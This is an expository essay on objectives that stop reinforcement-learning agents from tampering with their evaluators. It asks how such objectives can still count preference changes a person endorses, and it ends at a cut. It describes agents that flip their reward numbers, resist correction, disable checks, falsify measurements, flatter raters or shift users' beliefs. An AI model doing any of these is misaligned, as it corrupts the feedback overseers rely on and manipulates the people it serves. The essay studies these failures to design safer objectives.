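# Letting endorsed preference change count in objectives that prevent reward tampering

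## What anti-tampering objectives leave out

An anti-tampering objective is a goal for an artificial agent, designed so that the agent gains nothing by altering whoever or whatever judges its behaviour. Such objectives are needed in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program (the agent) learns to act so as to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward comes from an evaluator, which is either a person or a reward function, a rule for scoring situations that engineers have fitted to the person's judgements. Reward tampering means raising the reward by changing the evaluator or the feedback it gives. An agent that can reach its evaluator may find this easier than doing the intended task.

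The main anti-tampering objectives score the agent against an evaluator it cannot influence. The agent then gains nothing from manipulation, but the objectives also discard changes of mind that nobody would call manipulation. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review a large body of psychology and economics which suggests that people form many of their preferences as they act, choose and use tools. After making a choice, people often come to value the chosen option more, especially if their first preference was weak or uncertain. A system that interacts with someone every day will take part in this process whether or not its designers intend it to. If its objective ignores every change it helped cause, it will ignore even a taste the person asked to acquire.

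### Tampering and the causal diagram

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define tampering by way of the conditions under which the user expects the evaluator to end up scoring the right things. Typically the agent must leave the evaluator's code alone, and also the feedback that trains it. The agent tampers if it influences the evaluator by making one of these conditions fail. (Fooling an intact evaluator with false inputs, such as a picture held in front of a camera, is a separate problem with remedies of its own.)

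Their running example is a gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the rewards for a rock and a diamond. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but at the start the evaluator wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. If the agent steps on a square that holds one of the numbers, that number flips. Passing the user is legitimate, but walking around the user or stepping on the numbers breaks the conditions. An agent that only maximises the reward it receives sets both numbers to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

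The definition separates good ways for the evaluator to change from bad ones, but the remedies mostly do not, which causes problems when a change is welcome.

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. Tampering has since become a practical problem. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites agents that disabled checks and falsified measurements, and notes that an agent that rewrites its own supporting code can pass a tampered part on to its later versions.

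A causal influence diagram can often show which objectives invite tampering. It is a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may affect the second. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) identifies two sorts of route by which an action can raise the reward. The first runs through the state of the world, as when the agent moves a diamond and the score goes up. The second runs through the evaluator, and the designer wants to close this route.

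Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make the idea exact. Take any variable X, and suppose the agent could choose its decision's effect on X separately from that decision's effect on everything else. If the separate choice would make a difference to the expected reward, the agent has a control incentive over X. In symbols, let U be the total reward and X(d) the value X would take under some decision d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

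E[U when X is set to X(d)] ≠ E[U].

Their theorem is that a diagram allows a control incentive over X if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the action through X to the reward. Even when such a path exists, only some choices of numbers may produce the incentive, so a diagram can rule out a control incentive but cannot prove there is one. *MONA* (2025) applies this criterion to a newer training method, showing that an agent which optimises one step at a time, using an overseer's approval of that step, has no control incentive over later states and rewards.

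Their own example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts can influence the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the system may gain by shifting those opinions, say by stirring up emotions that make clicks easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, so that changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward.

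A comment under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a critique of this repair, describes a site that suggests five posts in a row to a user who leaves as soon as they don't click on one. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who has read one panda post will click on all the rest. Five cat posts then bring in about 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts bring in 2. The repaired system calculates clicks from the user's original opinions, which give the panda series only about 0.66, so it shows cats. That is a good result if the panda habit would have been a nuisance, but the system would also show cats to a user who would have been delighted to discover pandas.

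### Scoring by the current evaluator

The oldest way to close the route through the evaluator goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007 on programs able to rewrite any part of themselves. Write Sₜ for the state of the world at step t, Θₜ for the evaluator at that step, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) for the score this evaluator gives to that state. From step k onwards, a standard agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

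where every future state meets the evaluator of its own day. Current-reward-function optimisation puts the present evaluator in all the places:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

The present evaluator is already in place when the agent acts, so no action can change it. But later evaluators will judge the agent's later actions, and this leaves open how the agent should treat that. Everitt and colleagues analyse two approaches.

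An agent that takes those future changes into account predicts at step 1 that at step 2 it will serve whatever evaluator it has by then, which may lead it to take actions that the current evaluator values little. A path therefore runs from the first action to the next evaluator, then to the next action, and through the state of the world to a reward that the current evaluator assigns. Under three assumptions (set out below), the agent's only remaining control incentive is to keep the evaluator as it is. In the gridworld, the agent avoids the squares that hold the numbers, as the designer hoped, but it also avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Such an agent resists any change to its evaluator, whether it is a correction or vandalism.

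Alternatively, the agent can ignore future changes to its evaluator. It picks each action as if today's evaluator would also guide all its later actions, although tomorrow's evaluator will guide tomorrow's. This removes the path through the next evaluator, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent a change. In the gridworld, it neither avoids the user nor changes the numbers, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

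An agent that ignores future changes to its evaluator uses the current evaluator at every step, regardless of how that evaluator came about. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained such an agent in a related gridworld, where the agent can push around words that define what earns reward. It collected less reward than a standard agent but did far better at the intended task of fetching diamonds. However, if it accidentally moved the reward word, it could switch to collecting rocks from then on. Admitting a change here means letting the changed evaluator score the agent, instead of the old evaluator or a hypothetical one. This agent therefore admits every change that has already happened, including those it caused by accident. It also plans badly for changes it could foresee. For example, it may move rocks into the goal area and later move them out again to make room for diamonds.

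Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the evaluator from accidents or to let the user change it. This framing makes sense when the evaluator is software, and so do the three assumptions behind their results. The evaluator must not directly affect the rest of the world, it must carry no information about how the world will develop, and it must judge states of the world, not what future evaluators will be like. (The agent that ignores future changes needs only the first and last assumptions.) These assumptions fit a person poorly, because her tastes directly affect the world by determining what she buys and whom she spends her evenings with, and she may care what sort of person she becomes.

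### The counterfactual evaluator

A different approach does without the present evaluator and asks what the evaluator would have become in the agent's absence, or nearly so. The designer fixes a default policy, a plain and non-optimised way of acting, often doing nothing. The agent learns how the evaluator responds to events, works out how it would have developed had the agent followed the default policy, and then maximises

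R(Sₖ₊₁; Θ̃ₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θ̃ₘ),

where the tilde marks this counterfactual evaluator. The states are the real ones, which the agent's actions do affect. The scores come from an evaluator in a world where the agent never took those actions, so the agent cannot move them. The design belongs to a family known as uninfluenceable learning. It keeps one incentive, towards information: the agent gains by finding out more exactly what the counterfactual evaluator is, and Everitt and colleagues admit that this could extend to interrogating the user by force.

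In the gridworld, the default policy walks to the user and stays there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the evaluator, so it collects diamonds. If the default had been to stand still, nobody would have passed the user, the user would not have made the correction, and the counterfactual evaluator would have rewarded rocks to the end. By choosing the default policy, the designer therefore also decides in advance which changes of mind will count.

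Unlike the agent that ignores future changes, this one can prepare for changes to the evaluator that would happen anyway. The drawback, which Everitt and colleagues mention in a single sentence, is that the agent may ignore a real update that would not have happened under the default policy. If the update is a code patch, the user can probably find another way to install it. A person who has learned something through the agent has no such alternative, because the counterfactual, by construction, excludes everything she learned that way.

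### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea from evaluators to any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to specify a reward for and open to deliberate manipulation. Its examples include a person's political beliefs and a reward function. The agent should pursue the effects of its action on the reward, except those that run through the protected variable, Z.

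To compute this, the designer picks a default action ā and asks what course Z would take after it. Call that course Z(ā). Each candidate action a then receives the score

U(π, a, Z(ā)),

which is the total reward that would follow if the agent took action a now and followed policy π afterwards, while Z behaved throughout as if the agent had chosen ā. (The full definition subtracts the expected reward under ā, which is the same for all candidates and so does not affect the choice.) In the diagram, this amounts to deleting every arrow by which the action could reach Z. The approach also drops the assumption that the evaluator has no direct effect on the world, because Z may influence other variables. It merely does so with its default values.

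Nobody can observe Z(ā), and over more than one time step no experiment can identify the effect without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore offer three estimates. The policy baseline simulates how Z would develop if the agent followed a trusted default policy. When that simulation isn't feasible, the state baseline uses a rule of thumb for how Z tends to develop from its current value. The fixed state, the crudest estimate, holds Z at its current value. All three formulas start from the current value of Z, though they also mention the initial value as an alternative and use it in one experiment. An agent that starts again from the current value at every step takes past changes to Z as given and excludes only future ones.

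In a small game that shows the consequence, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path (L) gets the agent there late, for a reward of 1. The short path (S) is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and S achieves nothing until they move. The agent can also barge (B), which earns no reward but pushes the person off the path and into the river. The person's position is the protected variable.

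| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path (L) | reward 1, game ends | reward 1, game ends |
| Short path (S) | nothing happens | reward 10, game ends |
| Barge (B) | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

A standard agent barges the person into the river, takes the short path and collects a reward of 10. The path-specific agent computes every action as if the person stayed where they are, so when it considers barging, the short path still appears worthless. It takes the long path and collects 1. Farquhar and colleagues then give the path-specific agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, so it occasionally barges by accident. At the next step, it plans from the person's new position in the river and deliberately takes the short path. Its average reward rises to 1.43. Under an ideal score that deducts 11 for a barge,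 it averages 0.9, compared with 1 for the path-specific agent without random actions and −1 for the standard agent.

They count this flexibility as a merit, and the longer walk doesn't seem to help anyone when a person is already in the river. The flexibility is less comfortable when it applies to a taste or belief instead of a position. If an agent unintentionally gets someone hooked on something, it will then serve that habit just as it would serve a taste the person had worked for years to acquire.

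Accidents may not be rare either. Removing a control incentive stops the agent from using a variable as a means, but the agent can still affect that variable as a by-product. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if the protected variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom harm it. In their simulation of a recommender system, users' preferences drifted even without the incentive. Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game that pairs a new player with a stronger one who carries a flashy, expensive sword. The new player loses, blames the lack of a sword and buys one. A designer can have the agent predict purchases from the player's original opinion of the swords, all else being equal, but it is unclear what else should stay equal. The match also teaches the player about the game, and this knowledge may be correlated with the opinion. An agent that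 tries to change the knowledge can then behave just as if it were trying to change the opinion. In reply, the researchers who introduced the control incentive agreed that removing it does not protect a variable from influence.

### Mira's jazz lessons

A made-up case helps compare the designs. Mira has a music player that learns from her ratings. An evening of pop is worth 1 to her and an evening of jazz 0. She suspects she is missing something in jazz, so she asks the player for lessons. After the lessons, jazz is worth 2 to her and pop is still worth 1, and she is pleased with the change.

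Suppose the player uses a counterfactual evaluator, and its default policy is to do nothing. Mira would never have had the lessons under that policy, so the counterfactual Mira still scores jazz at 0. The player therefore keeps playing pop, and the real Mira gets 1 an evening when she could have 2. If a friend had taught her regardless of what the player did, the counterfactual Mira would also have learned to love jazz, and the player would put it on. The outcomes differ even though the teaching, the taste and the pleasure are the same in both cases. If an advertiser had changed her taste regardless of what the player did, that change would count too.

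Another question is whether the player would give the lessons at all. Suppose twelve evenings remain and the lessons would take up two of them, each worth 0. Without lessons, Mira has twelve evenings of pop, for a total of 12. With lessons, the other ten evenings are worth a total of 20, judged by her preferences after she has learned to like jazz. The player could instead spend two evenings slipping a sponsor's jingles between the songs until Mira scores an evening of jingles at 3, a change she never asked for and would have refused. The table shows how each design values the lessons beforehand and what it plays after either change.

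| Objective | Value of giving the lessons, against 12 for refusing | Plays after the lessons | Plays after the jingle campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 20 | jazz | jingles |
| Current evaluator, future changes considered | 0 | jazz | jingles |
| Current evaluator, future changes ignored | 10 | jazz | jingles |
| Counterfactual evaluator | 10 | pop | pop |
| Path-specific, reset to the current state | 10 | jazz | jingles |
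| Path-specific, held at the initial state | 10 | pop | pop |

Only the standard agent gives Mira her lessons, and it would rather run the jingle campaign, from which it expects a score of 30. The agent that considers future changes has the strongest reason to refuse her, because it predicts that lessons would lead to ten evenings of jazz, all worthless to Mira as she is now. The other designs don't count her new taste against the lessons, only the two evenings they would waste. The table assumes that the score covers only the music, and a player that always obeyed requests would teach her whatever its objective. No objective in the table would lead an agent to play jazz after the lessons but avoid jingles after the campaign. The designs distinguish changes by when they happened or whether the agent had a part in them, without considering Mira's opinion of the change.

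Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which makes a wider comparison of eight objectives for people whose preferences change. They class the approach of Everitt and colleagues with objectives that judge everything by the person's initial preferences, and argue that these cause lock-in, which means holding people to preferences they have outgrown or would outgrow. For example, a therapy chatbot that had learned what a patient approved of at the outset would keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would later question. This classification is slightly unfair to an agent that rereads its evaluator at every step, but an agent that protects its evaluator from change produces much the same result. They class the approach of Farquhar and colleagues with objectives that follow a person's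 natural drift, the way the preferences would have developed without the agent. They object that such objectives leave no room for the agent to help a person improve on that drift, which is exactly Mira's complaint.

### What a rule for admitting changes has to do

A better rule would let the Mira who loves jazz after her lessons score the player, but not the Mira who loves jingles. This is hard because the two cases look alike from the outside: the player did something, Mira developed a taste, and she now reports high scores. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the bad case "preference laundering", in which a system's own aims become part of the user's preferences over a long period of interaction, so that the system seems only to be doing what the user wants. The difference does not always appear in the mathematics either.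 Carroll and colleagues observe that one can turn an objectionable influence into a desirable one by changing the story around an example while keeping its formal structure. The rule needs some further information, and the obvious candidate is what the person thinks of the change. An endorsement test is a rule that uses this information, admitting a change in the evaluator only if the person approves it in some specified judgement.

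But then the player can gain from Mira's approval. If its score depends on which version of Mira does the scoring, that depends on what she approves, and the player's actions can affect her approval, then a directed path runs from action to reward through her approval, and the criterion allows a control incentive over it. A player that can no longer raise its score by giving Mira a taste for jingles may still raise it by also convincing her that she had always wanted that taste. So the rule must also leave the player no reason to manufacture approval, which is hard to reconcile with counting Mira's change at all. To credit the player in advance for the pleasure its lessons will bring, the objective must contain a path from the player's action through the evaluator to the reward, and anti-tampering objectives remove that path. If the objective counts the change only after it happens, the player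 compares 10 with 12 and never gives the lessons.

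## Judging a change by the person's earlier or later self

The simplest endorsement test lets Mira judge the change, either as she is before the jazz lessons or as she is after them. Her earlier self is a safe judge because the player has not yet influenced her, but her later self is better informed because she knows what jazz sounds like to someone who likes it.

Carroll and colleagues show how badly a person's earlier and later selves can disagree. Alice has health problems, so she asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any unhealthy order she later places. Later, she tells it to forget that request and help her order fast food. Perhaps the assistant should hold her to the original request, or perhaps she has the right to overrule it. In a darker version, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her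 worries about her health achieves this better than constantly encouraging healthy eating. It ignores her first request and supports her bad habits, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. She now endorses everything the assistant did, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

### A reward function that changes with the person

Carroll and colleagues compare such judges exactly by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. That model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and one reward function. Their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) instead has one reward function for each "cognitive state" θ that the person might be in. An action can change the outside world, the person's cognitive state, or both. Each reward function can score any event, even one that happens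 while the person is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent what health-conscious Alice thinks of the burgers that contented Alice eats.

A cognitive state covers everything about a person that affects her scores, including her beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues define the reward function in a given state as whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person in that state, and such methods don't separate a lasting taste from a passing appetite or a false belief. A man who declines more food after breakfast may seem to have a different reward function from the one he had an hour earlier. Carroll and colleagues would prefer not to count satiety as a change of preference, but they doubt that engineers can filter out all such effects. A test that relies on the later self's judgment may therefore sometimes reflect a temporary state such as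 satiety rather than a lasting change of preference.

A designer who treats θ as part of the state and writes a single reward function must still decide which θ's score to use when an action moves the person from one θ to another and the two disagree. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can express any rule for scoring whole histories, if necessary by storing the entire history in the state, so the formalism gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

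Sometimes it doesn't matter whether a change is judged by the person's earlier or later self, because one policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the system could bring about. When no such policy exists, the situation is called normatively ambiguous.

### Bob before, during and after

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system either does nothing or shows him conspiracy theories. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The two Bobs score the system's actions as follows:

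| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he were to start believing them, while influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he were to stop.

Suppose the interaction lasts m steps (its horizon). Write xₜ for what happens at step t, θₜ for Bob's cognitive state as that step begins, and θₘ₊₁ for his state once everything is over. The initial-reward objective lets the earliest Bob score every step:

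R(x₁; θ₁) + R(x₂; θ₁) + … + R(xₘ; θ₁).

The final-reward objective gives the job to the last one:

R(x₁; θₘ₊₁) + R(x₂; θₘ₊₁) + … + R(xₘ; θₘ₊₁).

The real-time objective lets each Bob score the step he lives through:

R(x₁; θ₁) + R(x₂; θ₂) + … + R(xₘ; θₘ).

Over three steps, the totals come out like this:

| Objective | Do nothing three times | Show theories three times |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward, natural Bob at the start | 30 | −300 |
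| Initial reward, influenced Bob at the start | −300 | 300 |
| Final reward, natural Bob at the start | 30 | 300 |
| Real-time reward, natural Bob at the start | 30 | 100 |

Initial reward scores outcomes by the preferences Bob had on the first day. This protects natural Bob, which seems right, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first meets him, it protects that too. If he then came to his senses by chance halfway through, the system would try to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist against his current wishes, because his first-day preferences would still determine the score. This is lock-in, and asking Bob again from time to time may not fix it, since he will repeat his old preferences if the system has kept him in his old state.

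A system can also lock in people's preferences by keeping them away from experiences that would change them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human who grows fonder of whichever task they do. The human starts out caring only about carrying plates, but putting a single onion in a pot would shift half of that preference to onions. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to stop the human from using the onion, even where using it would improve the score. Mira's player has a similar reason to withhold the jazz lessons she asked for, since its objective doesn't account for her view of the change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their model.

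The earlier self does not always resist change, either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves the ambitious Derek pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though Derek the poet values each step at −10. Carroll and colleagues point out that the loss to the later self can be arbitrarily large.

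Final reward has the opposite fault. It favours influencing Bob even when there is only one step, because the Bob who results from that step scores it at 100, while natural Bob would have scored inaction at 10. The system's last action helps determine which version of the person evaluates all the steps, and that version then approves of them. With Derek, the best plan under final reward is for the assistant to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, so that the ambitious Derek returns in time to approve of the miserable years before. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot trained this way may learn to win raters over with flattery or a show of authority.

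Real-time reward looks like a fair compromise, and recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to it. If the system shows Bob theories at every step, natural Bob scores the first step at −100 and influenced Bob scores each of the remaining m − 1 steps at 100, for a total of 100m − 200. Doing nothing totals 10m. Influence therefore scores higher when 90m > 200, so with three or more steps. With two steps, inaction scores higher, by 20 to 0.

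Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for deterministic cases with two cognitive states, where the person cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward that the system can sustain after the change is higher than the best average without it, then making the change is always optimal under real-time reward over a long enough horizon.

A short horizon would protect Bob, but it does not separate good influence from bad. Mira's lessons take two evenings and then yield 2 an evening instead of 1, so they raise the total only if more than four evenings remain. The jingle campaign also takes two evenings but then yields 3 an evening, so it raises the total even if only four remain. A player that looked exactly four evenings ahead would have a reason to run the campaign but not to give the lessons.

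A defender of real-time reward could accept the verdict on Bob. If the numbers are right, his years as a believer contain more satisfaction, which easily outweighs the discomfort of the first step. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes satisfaction can be added up over time and that a point means the same to both Bobs. If natural Bob understood how the sum worked, he could exaggerate his scores to block the change. Over twelve steps, he would have to score his first exposure below −980. Influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two could keep exaggerating without limit.

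Another of their examples shows that real-time reward relies on both selves scoring on a common scale. A person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction. Yet over three steps, the system does best by influencing the person twice and then stopping, for a total of 45, against 15 for inaction throughout. Real-time reward therefore favors a change that neither self wants, only because the changed self gives both options higher scores.

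### Diana, and what the numbers leave out

Diana, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, poses a problem for the view that the natural self should always prevail. She is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to work out, which would energise her. When tired, she scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

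These are Bob's numbers. The effects of the actions are the same too: a nudge produces the energised state, and inaction brings back the tired one. Yet many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would want the trainer to get Diana off the couch. Carroll and colleagues build an argument on the pair:

1. The two models are identical in their states, actions, effects and scores, and differ only in what the labels mean.
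2. A general-purpose objective works from the model and ignores the labels, so it must recommend the same policy in both cases.
3. The right policy differs, because the system should leave Bob alone and should nudge Diana.
4. Any general-purpose objective therefore gets at least one of the two cases wrong.

Even if every situation has a single correct answer, the model's structure may not be enough to determine it, a problem they call unidentifiability.

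The claim about Diana is the easiest to dispute, and Carroll and colleagues adopt it only for the sake of argument. She may have good reason to stay on the couch, and a trainer that overrides her could be disrespecting her autonomy. But the argument needs only one pair of cases with the same numbers and different right answers, and Mira's case gives a less debatable pair. If the value of an evening of jingles were 2 instead of 3, the campaign and the lessons would both give two evenings at 0 followed by ten at 2, even though she asked for the lessons and would have refused the campaign.

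One can also question whether an objective has to ignore the labels. A designer building only a personal trainer can favour the energised user, and one building a news filter can favour the user who has not yet seen the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues grant this, but they have in mind systems such as social media feeds, which may draw people towards new hobbies, holiday destinations or political parties. They doubt that anyone could write a suitable rule for every such case in advance.

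The most serious objection is that the model is incomplete. If it matters that Mira asked for the lessons, or that the theories would mislead Bob, then a proper model should include those facts, and the two cases in each pair would no longer look alike. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on what the model omits. They reply that it would be very hard in practice to elicit every morally relevant fact from people, especially as rewards, and that learning methods could easily produce the same numbers for situations we judge differently. Even a person's true scores might be the same for such situations, since nothing ensures that scores from different people, or from one person at different times, share a scale.

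This reply is mostly about what engineers can achieve, so it doesn't rule out a test that draws on more information. It is a much stronger objection to tests that use only the scores of actual selves. If their earlier selves judge, the tired Diana stays on the couch and Bob stays as he is, whereas both change if their later selves judge.

### Why no self has obvious authority

The same difficulty arises in the policy debate over nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Supporters often say that nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) defends this standard but asks whether people should judge before or after the nudge, and what to do if they like the result only because the nudge changed their preferences. He distinguishes such cases from those where people have clear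 preferences beforehand and those where they need help with self-control. Diana arguably has a problem of self-control, while Bob's later preferences come from the influence itself. This may be why our intuitions about them differ, but their scores don't reflect the difference.

Some choices change people so deeply that the standard gives no answer. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, discuss transformative experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, which give people knowledge they could not have had otherwise and may also change what they care about most. They argue that people may be happy with their choice whichever way they go, so asking them afterwards does not show which option was better. If Mira could have come to love either jazz or opera, her later approval would support both equally. Paul and Sunstein suggest that an independent measure of welfare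 might decide between the options, though they admit that the goods may be hard to compare.

Perhaps a better judge would stand outside time and consider a whole life at once. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Parfit rejected this as a practical possibility, because every evaluation comes from someone living at a particular moment. They match initial reward with a theory that Parfit discusses, on which a rational person acts on present aims and gives no special weight to future ones. His rival "self-interest theory", on which people should do what is best for them in the long run, is harder to turn into an objective, because it does not specify which self decides what is best. (An idealised self, wiser than any of the actual ones, is yet another candidate.)

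If no single self has the authority to judge a change, a person's earlier and later selves might share it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for changing selves*, describes his long struggle to decide whether to adopt a child. Someone's present values may favour staying child-free, while the values they would have as a parent may favour having the child. He concludes that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. In his theory, as Carroll and colleagues explain it, a person decides by taking a weighted average of what their selves want.

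An AI's objective would then depend heavily on the weights. Carroll and colleagues warn that a person who revises the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans. They also doubt that the weights can be separated from present preferences, since natural Bob's −100 presumably already reflects how little he cares about the happiness of a future Bob who believes in conspiracies. An average also needs a common scale, and the generous marker could outvote everyone else because there wasn't one.

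### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that avoids both weights and comparisons. Write EU(π; θ) for the total reward that the self in state θ expects from policy π, scoring every step by its own standards. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every reachable θ,

so that no self would rather the system had done nothing. Several policies may pass, so the full rule, which they call ParetoUD, adds that no other passing policy may be better for one self and at least as good for all the rest. It generalises a test that Pettigrew proposed for nudges, on which people must agree both before and after a nudge that it was beneficial. Pettigrew introduced the double requirement because a manipulative nudge can produce its own approval afterwards.

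The rule is attractive because it resists manipulation. Every self that the system could bring about already has a veto, so turning Bob into a believer adds no vote for that change. A single enthusiastic self also cannot force a change through, however high its scores.

ParetoUD also works well when a person's current and possible future selves all want to avoid the same situation. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could talk Taylor into either career. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the current Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore lets the system recommend either career, without settling which is better.

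Agreement of this kind is rare. Natural Bob loses 110 points each time the system shows him a theory instead of doing nothing, so every policy with any chance of showing him one fails. The same calculation leaves Diana on the couch. Mira doesn't get her lessons either, because her earlier self, who does not yet like jazz, would veto them. In four of the five small examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies, ParetoUD leads to the default policy. They suggest that when no policy but the default passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. It would be strange to give that advice about a music teacher, though it may be sound for a conspiracy feed.

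Unanimity can also let through a change that looks bad. In the remaining example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, and he always falls one unit short of his target. An AI system can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every Charlie, calm or anxious, prefers two units to one, so the rule allows the scare. But Charlie's score falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries far more about water. The rule doesn't count this loss because it compares policies using one cognitive state at a time. Calm Charlie scores the extra water without feeling the fear, and anxious Charlie would be anxious under either policy. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is rather implausible, and they list the verdict as hard to assess. Still, it shows that every self can approve a policy that does harm by changing the person from one self to another.

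### When an agent's present values judge its own updates

Letting the earlier self judge has worked better for software that screens changes to its own values. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the old idea behind current-reward-function optimisation into a working training method. The method targets reward hacking, including reward tampering, in which an agent collects more measured reward while doing worse at the intended task.

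The agent keeps a learned model of the reward, R, and an estimate of long-run reward, Q. When it has a new experience whose reward differs noticeably from what R predicted, it makes two copies of itself. One trains for a while on the experiences the agent has already stored, and the other trains for just as long on those experiences plus the new one. The agent then tries out both copies and scores each of them by its own present, frozen estimates:

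R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where s and a are the states and actions of the trial run, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The agent stores the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the experience and starts the episode again.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds, including a version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, and on three simulated robots to which they had added false sources of reward. One robot arm could earn a one-off bonus of 50 by keeping its tip in a small region for 15 frames instead of reaching for its target. Ordinary agents learned to exploit the false rewards. Across ten runs in each environment, agents with the new method performed about as well at the intended task as agents trained directly on the true reward. In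 a variant of a box-pushing game where an unexpected bonus did not interfere with the task, the agent accepted every experience and learned the best policy, so the method doesn't simply reject anything unfamiliar.

In another variant, the agent looked only one training step ahead, comparing its behaviour before and after that step, and it no longer avoided hacking reliably. Its behaviour changes only once its estimates have begun to favour the hack, and by then the agent judging the change has itself changed. Something similar could happen to a person whose tastes shift a little each evening, if each evening's self judges only the latest shift.

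The benefit did not always come from the screening itself. When Opryshko and colleagues removed it and simply froze the reward model after its initial training, the agent still matched the ideal performance in five of the seven environments. In a sixth, where a supervisor punished a forbidden shortcut only when present, the frozen model led to hacking, while the screened agent held up. (They do not consider the comparison fair in the last environment, because there the screening also relied on an accurate model of the world.)

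They also prove that, if the agent's estimate of a policy's true value is never off by more than ε, it rejects every experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε and accepts every one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The guarantee depends on good initial values, and the method needs a starting set of experiences free of hacking. Without any initial training, the agent did no better than an ordinary one. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences. The same problem arises with the Bob who is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first interacts with him.

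In these experiments, the true reward stays fixed, and the agent's present values are an estimate of it. A change that scores badly by those values is therefore probably a mistake. The guarantee has no clear meaning for Mira, because there is no fixed true score for jazz against which to measure her earlier and later tastes. The method accepts better ways of getting what the agent already values, such as a shorter path to the goal, but Mira's lessons would change what she values. If she judged the lessons by her present tastes in the same way, she would reject them.

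A program can also copy itself, train both copies and have the unchanged original compare the results, but nobody can do this with Mira. The player would have to predict what she will be like after the lessons and describe that person to her, and how it words the description could influence her answer.

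## Counting changes that match natural drift

In one proposal, the designer consults neither the present Mira nor the future one, and so doesn't have to describe the future Mira to the present one. Instead, the designer predicts how Mira's preferences would have developed without the player's influence, and treats that course, her natural drift, as legitimate. People's tastes change anyway, so an objective that follows natural drift can avoid lock-in without letting the agent choose which changes happen. For example, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when he first used the system, it would show him theories once and then stop, because without the system he would no longer have been a conspiracy theorist by the next step.

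### Three ways to use the prediction

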